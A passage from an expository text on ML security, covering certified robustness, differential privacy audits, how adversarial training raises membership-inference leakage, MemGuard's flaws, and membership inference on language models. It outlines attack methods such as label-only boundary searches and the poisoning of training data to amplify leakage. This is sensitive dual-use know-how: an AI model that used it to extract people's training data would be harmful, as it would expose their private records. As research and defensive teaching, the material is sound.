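Smoothing also takes time. Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on a graphics card of that era. Labelling an ImageNet image without a certificate needed only 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. The Laplace-bridged method replaces much of the sampling with a formula and reportedly certifies images nearly ten times faster.

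*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares smoothing with two other ways to get a certificate. One is formal verification, which tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the label an ordinary network assigns. Exact verification is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Most current verifiers therefore use a looser calculation, which sometimes fails to certify a safe input.

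The other way is to build the network so that its scores cannot change quickly. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance moves the list of scores by at most L times that distance. For Euclidean distances, the certified radius is

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L · √2).

The √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. With L = 1 and scores of 3.1 and 2.2, the radius is 0.9/1.41, or again about 0.64, but this certificate takes a single run of the network and involves no chance. The difficulty is in training, because multiplying the layer constants of an ordinary network usually gives a bound on L so large that the radius is useless. Developers therefore have to restrict every layer and train the network to keep its top scores far apart.

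The main criticism of this approach has been its poor results on large image datasets. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends it to networks with billions of parameters and reports higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than earlier work, by 8% at a radius of 1 and by 3% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14).

These radii are far too small for the hospital's original budget, which allows a Euclidean length of about 7. A certified radius of 0.64 covers a change of less than one grey level per pixel if the change is spread evenly. To cover the full budget with 100,000 copies, the hospital would need a noise level of at least 1.8, nearly twice the range from black to white. Larger images tolerate more noise, but probably not that much. The hospital can either certify a much smaller budget or accept that its 40% robust accuracy is only an upper bound.

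### Differential privacy

In privacy, the proof is about the training procedure. A procedure satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε and δ if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

P[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε · P[result from D′ is in S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the random numbers used in training. S might contain every model that gives a certain patient's X-ray a 95% probability of pneumonia. If training without the patient's data produces such a model 1% of the time, then at ε = 1 training with the data can produce one at most 2.7% of the time, plus δ. The δ term allows for rare larger leaks, and experimenters often set it to 10⁻⁵.

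The inequality holds for every record, including the X-ray with the unusual implant, even if the attacker knows all the other records. It still holds if someone finds a new way to analyse the finished model.

Ordinary training gives no such guarantee, because a single unusual record can have a very large gradient. DP-SGD, the standard private training method, comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Each training step works as follows:

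1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit c to length c.
4. Add the gradients together, then add Gaussian noise in proportion to c.
5. Move the model's parameters against the noisy total.

With c = 1, an X-ray's gradient of length 8 is divided by 8. No record can then move the total by more than 1, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Every step still leaks a little, so a calculation called a privacy accountant combines the leakage from all the steps into a final ε.

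The noise lowers accuracy. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) reached 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, close to the best private result of the time, whereas ordinary training exceeds 93%. According to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), results also depend heavily on the clipping limit, the amount of noise, the batch size and other settings.

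### The limit on membership inference

The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let S be the set of models for which an attacker would call a given record a member. A model trained with the record falls in S with a probability equal to the attacker's true positive rate. For a model trained without the record, that probability is the false positive rate. The inequality becomes

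true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, with δ close to zero, it gives these limits:

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | No limit (the formula gives 298%) |

At ε = 1, no attacker can correctly identify a member even three times as often as they mistake a non-member for a member. At ε = 8, the inequality rules out nothing at this false positive rate, including the 8.4% true positive rate that the likelihood ratio attack achieved on CIFAR-10 models with no defence.

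### Privacy audits

A privacy audit runs the inequality backwards. If an attack achieves certain rates, the true ε must be at least

ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

If an attack identifies 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate is 50 times its false positive rate, so ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9.

However, the auditor has only estimates of the two rates. Suppose they train 1,000 models with a record and 1,000 without it, and the attack gives 50 true positives and one false positive. The auditor has to replace the true positive rate with a lower confidence limit and the false positive rate with an upper one, usually using the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is based on the exact binomial distribution. With 95% confidence overall, the limits are 3.7% and 0.56%, and the audit supports only ε ≥ 1.9. With 100,000 models of each kind and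 the same observed rates, it supports ε ≥ 3.7.

Because the guarantee covers every possible record, the auditor can plant a canary that is especially easy to detect, such as a mislabelled image. If the attack fails to detect it, the auditor has found no violation but might still find one with another record.

The size of the gap also depends on what the attacker can see. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who observes the parameters after every step. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) measured leakage under attackers of different strengths, and Steinke and colleagues cite it as showing that the proof is tight for the attacker it assumes. The hospital's outsider sees only the finished model's outputs. If an audit with that attacker gives a much lower figure than the proven ε, either the outsider learns less than the attacker in the proof or the attack was weak, and the audit result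 alone is not enough to determine which.

### An audit that found a bug

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited the released code of Backpropagation Clipping, a published training method, and showed that it leaked far more than its proof allowed. The method had trained a digit classifier on MNIST to 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵.

They took a digit from the MNIST test set, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner. Then they trained 100,000 models on MNIST plus this image and another 100,000 on MNIST alone. The attack classified the image as a training member whenever a model's loss on it was below 2.64.

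| | Result |
|---|---|
| True positives | 4,922 of 100,000 (4.9%) |
| False positives | 174 of 100,000 (0.17%) |
| Highest true positive rate allowed by the claimed ε | About 0.22% |
| Confidence limits on the two rates | Above 4.49% and below 0.27% |
| Resulting lower bound on ε | 2.79 |

The two confidence limits had less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of being wrong, so the true ε was almost certainly more than ten times the claimed value. Tramèr and colleagues note that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

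The code added too little noise. The software averages the loss over a batch, so each record's gradient was already divided by the batch size when the code clipped it. The code then divided by the batch size again when calculating how much one record could change the total. With batches of 4,096 records, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's developers accepted the finding and increased the noise to the correct amount, which significantly reduced accuracy.

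Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar earlier mistakes. They suggest a simple test. If one record can supposedly change a batch's gradient by at most s, the whole gradient can't be longer than s times the number of records. The faulty code failed this test.

### Auditing with one training run

Few developers can train a large model a thousand times to audit it. Steinke and colleagues showed how to run an audit with a single training run by planting many canaries at once:

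1. Choose the canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train one model on the included canaries and the rest of the training data.
3. Give each canary a score that should be higher if the model trained on it.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and make no guess for the others.
5. Compute a lower bound on ε from the number of correct guesses.

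Before training, the odds that a canary is included are even. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, seeing the trained model can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the observed odds of 9 to 1 suggest an ε of ln 9, or about 2.2. The lower bound at 95% confidence, which allows for lucky guesses, is 1.6.

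The guesses are not independent, because they all concern the same model. Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses is still no more likely to be high than if each guess were an independent coin flip with this maximum probability of being correct. A nonzero δ adds a small correction.

The experiment tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and an attacker who saw every training step and could insert records with any gradient. The canaries lowered accuracy at ε = 8 from 78% to 76%.

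| Proven upper bound on ε | Measured lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

Some of this gap comes from the audit method. An audit with many runs can get as close as desired to the true ε if the auditor picks the right pair of training sets. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that one-run audits seem to stay below the true value for some procedures. According to *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), this happens even when the procedure simply adds Gaussian noise, however carefully the auditor tunes the settings.

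Later researchers have raised the lower bounds. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) uses stronger membership attacks and gets bounds up to three times as high in some tests. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) add up the canaries' scores, because turning each score into a yes-or-no guess discards information. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the whole trade-off between false positives and false negatives, and claim bounds that match the true value for several procedures. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) removes the need for a special training run.

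But some published lower bounds are too high. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that many auditors try several thresholds or numbers of guesses and report the highest bound. With enough attempts, one will give a high bound by chance. Steinke and colleagues also reported the highest of several bounds and acknowledged that it reduced their confidence level. In a re-analysis of earlier audits, the reported lower bounds exceeded the proven upper bounds up to four times more often than the stated confidence level allows. Valid methods gave bounds between 5% and 93% lower.

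An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one set of results and computing the bound on another. Tramèr and colleagues chose both the planted image and the threshold using models separate from those used to compute the bound. The auditor can also divide the permitted chance of error among the attempts. An auditor who tries 20 thresholds fixed in advance and wants 95% confidence overall would compute each bound with a 0.25% chance of error. Without such a correction, the auditor could wrongly conclude that a correct program breaks its guarantee.

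### What a proof does not cover

A proof about an algorithm applies only to code that implements that algorithm. A program may add too little noise or draw its batches differently than the proof assumes. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) predicts more such errors as less expert users adopt private training. Large systems also chain many components, which makes faults hard to find from inputs and outputs alone. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) therefore proposes audits that also look inside the program.

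Correct code can still rely on wrong assumptions. If a guarantee of ε = 1 covers single images, but a patient has five X-rays in the training data, the guarantee for that patient weakens to ε = 5. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit on the attack's true positive rate then rises from 0.27% to about 15%.

A certificate for small Euclidean changes does not cover other changes, such as rotating an X-ray. It also shows only that the model's label is stable, so Brau and colleagues count an input towards certified accuracy only if that label is also correct.

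Finally, a guarantee can be valid but too weak to matter, such as the one with ε = 8 in the table above. A model with such a guarantee may still resist known attacks, as the DP-SGD models of Aerni and colleagues did, but the hospital should report the attack results separately from the proven ε.

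## Studying membership inference and adversarial examples together

The hospital has so far tested its classifier for adversarial examples and membership inference in separate experiments. But both attacks target the same model, and a defence against one can make the other easier. This can happen because both attacks depend on how closely the model fits its training data and how far an X-ray lies from the model's decision boundary, where the label changes from "clear" to "pneumonia".

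### Distance to the decision boundary

A simple classifier shows the connection. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a score z, and converts z into a confidence p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The Euclidean distance from an X-ray to the decision boundary is z divided by the length of the list of weights, ‖w‖. Since z equals log(p/(1 − p)),

distance = log(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖.

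The numerator is the rescaled confidence φ from the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). If ‖w‖ = 4, an X-ray classified with 95% confidence lies 0.74 from the boundary, and one with 99% confidence lies 1.15 from it. For this model, the size of the smallest change that flips the label therefore gives the same information as the confidence. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) starts from this relation and argues that it roughly holds for deep networks too.

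Training moves a model's decision boundary away from the training images. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, searched for the smallest perturbation that would change each image's predicted label. On the most overfitted of their six CIFAR-10 models, these perturbations had an average length of 1.08 for members of the training set and 0.11 for non-members. Li and Zhang also estimated certified radii by adding Gaussian noise. The average radius was larger for members on 23 of 24 models, although sometimes only barely.

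### How robust training increases leakage

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its label constant in a region around each image, but it can only do this for training images. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether this makes those images easier to identify as training data. They trained models on Yale Face (photographs of 38 people's faces), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Three of their six defences were forms of adversarial training, and the other three trained the model to be provably robust.

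The attack classifies an image as a member of the training set if the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. The attacker measures this confidence on either the original image or an adversarial version made with projected gradient descent (PGD). Half of the candidates were members, and the researchers chose the threshold with the highest accuracy on the target model, so the results describe a well-informed attacker.

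| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Membership accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial training, b = 2/255 | 93.7% | 99.99% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| Adversarial training, b = 4/255 | 91.2% | 99.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| Adversarial training, b = 8/255 | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

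The gap between the two robust accuracies accounts for most of the leakage. An attacker could classify an image as a member whenever PGD fails to change its label. Against the last model, this identifies 96.1% of members but also misclassifies 46.6% of non-members, for an accuracy of 74.7%. Also using the confidence raises accuracy by only one percentage point.

Song and colleagues also checked how much single training images influence the model. They removed ten images at a time, retrained, and measured how much the model's confidence on the removed images changed. Across 60 images, confidence changed more for the model with adversarial training than for the undefended one.

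On Yale Face, the attack's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 68.8% with PGD-based adversarial training and to 76.1% with one of the provable methods. The paper concludes that all six defences increase leakage, but its Fashion-MNIST results do not support this for the three provable methods, which lowered the attack's accuracy from 57.1% to at most 52.7%. The models trained with these methods fitted even their training images poorly, which left little difference between members and non-members for the attack to exploit.

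A model can also become more robust while leaking less membership information. On Fashion-MNIST, the same researchers added a training penalty that makes the network respond similarly to original and altered images. Robust accuracy on test images rose from 68.1% to 78.7%, and the membership inference attack's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 51.5%, close to random guessing. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by four points. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proves that robust training can make a model either more or less private, depending on the perturbation budget and the size of the training set.

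### Later tests with LiRA

Song and colleagues reported average accuracy, which can hide the worst leaks. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison using LiRA in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*. For each training method, they trained 128 networks, each on a random half of 60,000 images, then attacked ten of them and used the rest as shadow models. TRADES and AWP are variants of adversarial training. TRADES balances accuracy on original images against stable outputs on altered ones, and AWP also makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters.

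| Training method | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | CIFAR-10, true positives at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100, robust accuracy | CIFAR-100, true positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 8.2% | 0% | 34.2% |
| PGD adversarial training | 38.8% | 23.8% | 16.9% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 60.2% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% | 39.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 12.4% | 23.3% | 57.5% |

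Standard adversarial training nearly tripled the share of CIFAR-10 members that LiRA identified. But the least robust of the four defended models leaked the most, so a more robust model does not necessarily leak more. AWP fitted its CIFAR-10 training images less closely than the standard method did (93.2% accuracy against 99.2%), which may explain part of the difference in leakage. AWP's leakage varied too much between models to show a clear increase over no defence on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies come from a 20-step PGD attack, and a stronger attack might lower them or change their order.

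Li and colleagues also measured how far each image's memorisation score changed, where the score is the probability that a model labels an image correctly if trained on it, minus the probability if not. Adversarial training mainly raised the scores of images that ordinary training had not memorised. In their examples, the score of an already highly exposed image changed little. If the same holds for the hospital's X-rays, the patient with the unusual implant would be about as exposed as before, but many ordinary patients would become easier to identify.

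These figures assume a strong attacker. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) lists detailed knowledge of the target's architecture and training settings among LiRA's assumptions, and Li and colleagues gave every shadow model the same defence as its target. Li and colleagues' undefended models also reached 100% accuracy on training images. Jebreel and colleagues have since shown that LiRA does much worse against models trained to avoid overconfidence. The same techniques might shrink the increase caused by adversarial training, so the hospital should not assume that its leakage would triple.

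### Membership inference from labels alone

Some services return only a label, which removes the confidences that most membership attacks use. The attacker can still fall back on the simplest attack of Yeom and colleagues, which calls an image a member if the model labels it correctly. To do better, an attacker can estimate the distance to the decision boundary from labels. Choquette-Choo and colleagues do this with HopSkipJump, an existing method for making adversarial examples:

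1. Start from an image that the model labels differently from the X-ray.
2. Move along the decision boundary towards the X-ray, querying the model to stay on the wrong side.
3. Record the Euclidean distance between the X-ray and the closest wrongly labelled image.
4. Call the X-ray a member if this distance exceeds a threshold.

An X-ray that the model already mislabels gets a distance of zero. The attacker can set the threshold with a shadow model. For attackers without suitable data, Li and Zhang also propose measuring the distances for images of random pixels and treating those images as non-members.

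On CIFAR-100, Choquette-Choo and colleagues inferred membership with 83.5% accuracy from the correctness of predictions alone, 88.1% from confidences and 88.0% from boundary distances. The boundary attack needed about 2,500 queries per image to match a white-box version on CIFAR-10, which cost roughly $0.25. Another attack, which needs fewer queries, adds random noise to the image and counts how often the predicted label stays the same. It worked better than the other label-only attacks below 300 queries. The hospital's limit of 1,000 queries would therefore weaken the boundary attack but would not stop label-only attacks.

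Both 2020 papers report average results, mostly on small training sets and heavily overfitted models. According to *OSLO* (2024), label-only attacks generally struggle to identify many members at low false positive rates. This may be partly because their searches fail to find the nearest point on the decision boundary. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) found that the usual HopSkipJump search missed the shortest distance to the boundary for more than half of the images, because the result depended on the random starting image. Searching towards each wrong label separately fixed this for almost all images and improved the attack.

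A single distance threshold also applies the same cutoff to every record. In the earlier LiRA example, the ordinary X-ray had an average φ of 5.0 when the model was not trained on it and 5.5 when it was, while the average for the X-ray with the implant rose from −1.0 to 3.0. With ‖w‖ = 4, the ordinary X-ray is 1.25 from the boundary as a non-member and the X-ray with the implant is 0.75 from it as a member, so an attack that uses distance alone would wrongly rank the non-member as more likely to be a member.

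This also resolves an apparent contradiction. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) states that memorised records lie closer to the boundary, whereas Li and Zhang found that members lie farther away. The first comparison is between unusual and ordinary training records, and the second is between training records and new ones.

### MemGuard and confidence masking

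MemGuard uses adversarial examples as a privacy defence. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, observed that many membership attackers train a classifier on the target model's confidences, and that this classifier can itself be fooled. The defence leaves the target model unchanged and alters its outputs in two stages:

1. The defender trains a membership classifier as a stand-in for the attacker's. For each query, the defender then looks for a small change to the confidences that makes this classifier unsure. The altered confidences must still sum to 1 and give the same label.
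2. The defender applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set limit.

Suppose the hospital's model returns 99% "clear" and 1% "pneumonia", and the first stage changes this to 70% and 30%. The total distortion is 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58. If the limit on average distortion is 0.29, the defender applies the change half the time. The method relies on transfer, the tendency of changes that fool the defender's classifier to also fool the attacker's.

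But the label is always "clear", with or without the change. A label-only attacker who searches for the boundary gets exactly the same answers as before. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this against a version of MemGuard that could change the confidences in any way that preserved the label. On four datasets without images, their label-only attack used random noise:

| Dataset | Correctness alone | Confidences, no defence | Confidences, MemGuard | Label-only, MemGuard |
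|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

The label-only results were identical without MemGuard. An attacker who sees the confidences also sees the label, so they should never do worse than one who only checks whether the label is correct. The fourth column, which looks like perfect privacy, should therefore have worried anyone who compared it with the second.

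Jia and colleagues considered an attacker who hardens the membership classifier with adversarial training, but that attacker still relied on the confidences, which MemGuard controls. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this kind of defence confidence masking, by analogy with gradient masking, and say that the original evaluation used attacks tuned on models without MemGuard. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, likewise found that existing membership defences looked less effective under improved attacks than their papers had reported.

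MemGuard can also distort a robustness test. It preserves every label, so it cannot change the model's true robust accuracy, but it could make an evasion attack that follows the returned confidences less effective. The hospital might then wrongly conclude that the privacy defence makes the model more robust.

### Poisoned data and other people's privacy

Membership inference normally assumes an attacker who only observes the model. *Truth Serum* (2022) studies attackers who also poison the training data to make the model leak more about other people's records. It tests membership inference, attribute inference and extraction of training text from language models. The membership attacks target either chosen records or records in general.

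Suppose the dishonest clinic also supplies training images to the hospital. It could submit several copies of a patient's clear X-ray with the label "pneumonia". If the hospital did not train on the patient's real record, the model would learn the wrong label. If it did, the correct label would pull the model's confidence back towards "clear". The copies could therefore widen the difference in confidence that a membership attack relies on.

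In the hospital's membership threat model, the attacker cannot influence training, so a low score under that model would not rule out this attack. Differential privacy still limits the leakage, because its guarantee holds for every training set, including one that an attacker has partly written.

### Which interactions are established

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan conjecture that such side effects all arise because a defence changes how much a model overfits or memorises, which changes its exposure to other attacks. Their framework lists factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, including the size of the training set, the model's capacity and the distance of records from the decision boundary. They use it to organise earlier findings and to predict two untested interactions, which they confirm in experiments.

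There is good experimental evidence that adversarial training affects membership leakage, since the effect appeared with different attacks and on several datasets. Its size depends on the method and on how well the model fits the training data, and it can disappear, as it did on Fashion-MNIST.

Overfitting alone does not explain the results. Li and colleagues compared methods of altering training images on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.71 between the accuracy gap and leakage when they used a simple confidence attack, but only 0.22 with LiRA. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models on shifted copies of each image, which raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7%. But an attacker who queried the model with the same shifts became more successful, because the model had also fitted the shifted copies.

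*Amulet* (2025) introduces a software library for testing these effects. It distinguishes whether two defences weaken each other when combined from whether a single defence changes the risk from an attack it was not designed for. It notes that the factors behind the second effect have not yet been comprehensively evaluated. Developers therefore have to measure side effects, because they cannot reliably predict them from a model's size or accuracy gap.

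### One threat model for both tests

A defence against membership inference or adversarial examples should be tested against both, on the same trained model and under one stated threat model. The attackers may have different goals, but the assumptions about what each can access must be consistent. The hospital assumes that the clinic knows the model's parameters and that the outsider does not. If the parameters might leak, the hospital should also run a membership inference attack that uses them, or explain why the outsider could not get them.

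Before adopting adversarial training, the hospital should measure clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the true positive rate at 0.1% false positives for the old and new models. The 100 shadow models must also be trained with the new defence, and with ten PGD steps per batch, each takes about eleven times as many gradient computations as before. The membership attacker should also try adversarial versions of the X-rays and a label-only attack. Song and colleagues found that the attacker needs only a rough idea of the perturbation budget used in training, so keeping it secret would offer little protection.

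A privacy defence should in turn be tested for its effect on adversarial robustness. If the hospital adds noise to the model's outputs, it should test robustness with a label-only attack and with a white-box attack on the underlying model. If it changes how the model is trained, it should repeat the full evasion test, because the decision boundary will have moved.

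## Testing membership inference on language models

The hospital could measure its classifier's leakage because it knew which X-rays it had trained on and had 20,000 others from the same pool. People who test large language models often have neither advantage. Many developers keep their training data secret. The data come largely from the web, where the same passages appear on many pages, so parts of a text may be in the training set even if the developer never collected the text itself. A developer who trains on nearly everything available also leaves few comparable texts to use as non-members.

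A language model predicts text one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. Its loss on a passage is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. As with the hospital's classifier, a low loss suggests that the passage was in the training data, but a familiar phrase has a low loss under any good model. Most attacks therefore try to correct for how predictable the text is.

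### Near chance on the Pile

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text that has its own test set. For each of seven sources within the Pile, the researchers took 1,000 members from the training set and 1,000 non-members from the test set, and cut each text to at most 200 words. The attacks compute the following scores:

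- Loss uses the model's loss alone.
- Reference subtracts the loss under a second, independently trained language model.
- Zlib divides the loss by the size of the text after compression.
- Neighbourhood subtracts the average loss on copies in which another model has replaced about 5% of the text.
- Min-k% averages −log p over only the least probable 20% of the tokens.

For the largest model, trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents, the attacks had these AUCs, where guessing gives 0.5:

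| Attack | Wikipedia | arXiv papers | GitHub code | Whole Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.678 | 0.513 |
| Reference | 0.579 | 0.555 | 0.559 | 0.558 |
| Zlib | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.690 | 0.515 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.519 | 0.660 | 0.511 |
| Min-k% | 0.517 | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.521 |

Outside GitHub, no attack reached 0.6 on any of the models in this comparison.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for the attacks' limited success. One is that developers usually train a language model for about one epoch, or one pass over the data, so each text has only a small effect on the model. On another set of models, trained for 1 to 14 epochs, the attacks became steadily more successful as the number of epochs grew.

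The other reason is that non-members overlap with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared in the training set, and for GitHub the figure was 76.9%. When the researchers kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%, the loss attack's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666, and the zlib attack's AUC on GitHub rose from 0.690 to 0.908. They do not recommend this as a test, because it selects the non-members that least resemble the training data.

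Some earlier papers had nevertheless reported AUCs above 0.7 on language models. They took members from text written before the model's developer stopped collecting data, and non-members from text written afterwards. Duan and colleagues built a similar test by keeping the Pile's Wikipedia articles, which date from before March 2020, as members and replacing the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The reference attack's AUC on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, although neither the model nor the attack had changed.

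The date difference also distorts the false positive rate. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of the newer articles as members, the reference attack flagged 7.5% of ordinary non-members from the Pile, and min-k% flagged 10.3%. The attacks were therefore partly detecting the age of the text. Duan and colleagues could not reconstruct the earlier papers' data, so they leave open whether dates explain the whole difference in results.

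### Blind baselines

A blind baseline is a classifier that tries to separate members from non-members using only the texts, without querying the model. In a fair test it should do no better than guessing. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built such classifiers for eight published test sets and compared them with the best results others had reported for attacks with access to a model.

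| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
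| LAION-MI (image captions) | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Blind baselines outperform the best published attack on WikiMIA, whose members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and whose non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. Das and colleagues first used a simple rule that labels a text a member if the latest date it mentions is before 2023. The rule misclassifies new pages that mention only old dates, but it still identified 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, more than the best published attack did. A classifier based on which words appear in the text, trained on 80% of the pages and tested on the rest, raised this to 94.7%.

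Test sets designed to avoid date differences still had other clues to membership. In the Gutenberg set, the members and non-members were all books first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg had added the non-members to its site later, after changing its standard preface. As a result, web links ending in ".htm" instead of ".html" helped to reveal the members. In LAION-MI, a translation program produced the non-members' captions and never used certain characters that appear in some members' captions. Even in consecutive months of arXiv papers, the term "GPT-4" was about 25 times as common in March 2023, when OpenAI released that model, as in February.

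The margins differ greatly, and on three of the eight sets the baseline is ahead by less than one percentage point. The blind classifiers also learned from labelled members and non-members, unlike an attack that only thresholds the loss. But a blind baseline that merely matches the attack is enough to discredit a test, because the attack's score could then come entirely from differences between the member and non-member texts. The attack may still extract something from the model, but these test sets cannot show it.

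Researchers still use some of these benchmarks because closed models offer few alternatives. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that needs only a model's text output. It gives the model the beginning of a document, samples several continuations and measures how much they overlap with the real one. On WikiMIA, it reached an AUC of up to 0.64 against versions of GPT-3.5. They acknowledge the date problem and built a harder set that compares Wikipedia summaries from before 2017 with versions of the same summaries from 2024 or later. This removes most differences in topic, but an updated summary may still mention recent events, so this set needs a blind baseline too.

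### Random splits

The most direct fix is to split the texts at random into members and non-members before training. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models trained on the Pile, which has an official test set, or on DataComp-LM. DataComp-LM's creators drew random subsets from a pool of 240 trillion tokens and trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on them. They usually filtered each subset before training, so a tester has to apply the same filter to the non-members.

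Removing duplicates after the split can undo the randomisation. Suppose a corpus contains two copies of some texts, and a coin flip assigns each copy to the training half or the test half. The developer then removes duplicates within the training half, and a tester removes any test document that also appears in it.

| Where the two copies land | Probability | Members left | Non-members left |
|---|---|---|---|
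| Both in training | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both in test | 1/4 | 0 | 2 |
| One in each | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

On average, each such text leaves 0.75 members and 0.5 non-members, while a text with a single copy leaves 0.5 of each. Kinds of text that people often copy, such as licences or press releases, would therefore be more common among members, and a blind classifier could learn to recognise them.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in test sets for Pythia, including the one that Duan and colleagues released. It cites Meeus and colleagues, who found that a classifier based only on words reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of that set's splits. The remedy is to remove duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it, which only the developer can do.

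### Checkpoints

Wang and colleagues instead use the order of a model's training data. Developers shuffle the data before training and often save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate stages. At a checkpoint partway through the first epoch, the model has trained on the texts before that point but not on those after it. Because the shuffle alone determined which texts came first, the two groups have the same distribution, and any duplicate removal before the shuffle affected both equally.

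The Pythia split uses the checkpoint at step 97,000. Its members come from all the earlier steps and its non-members from the next 1,500, which take the model roughly to the end of its first epoch. The split for OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, uses the checkpoint at step 400,000 and takes non-members from steps 401,000 to 452,000. Four blind baselines had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on the two splits, which is close to chance, so both splits passed.

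The experiments covered six attacks on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and five of those attacks on OLMo. Min-k%++ extends min-k% by comparing each token's probability with those of the other possible tokens. MoPe compares the model's loss on a text with the losses of slightly altered copies, and ReCaLL measures how the text's probability changes when other text comes before it.

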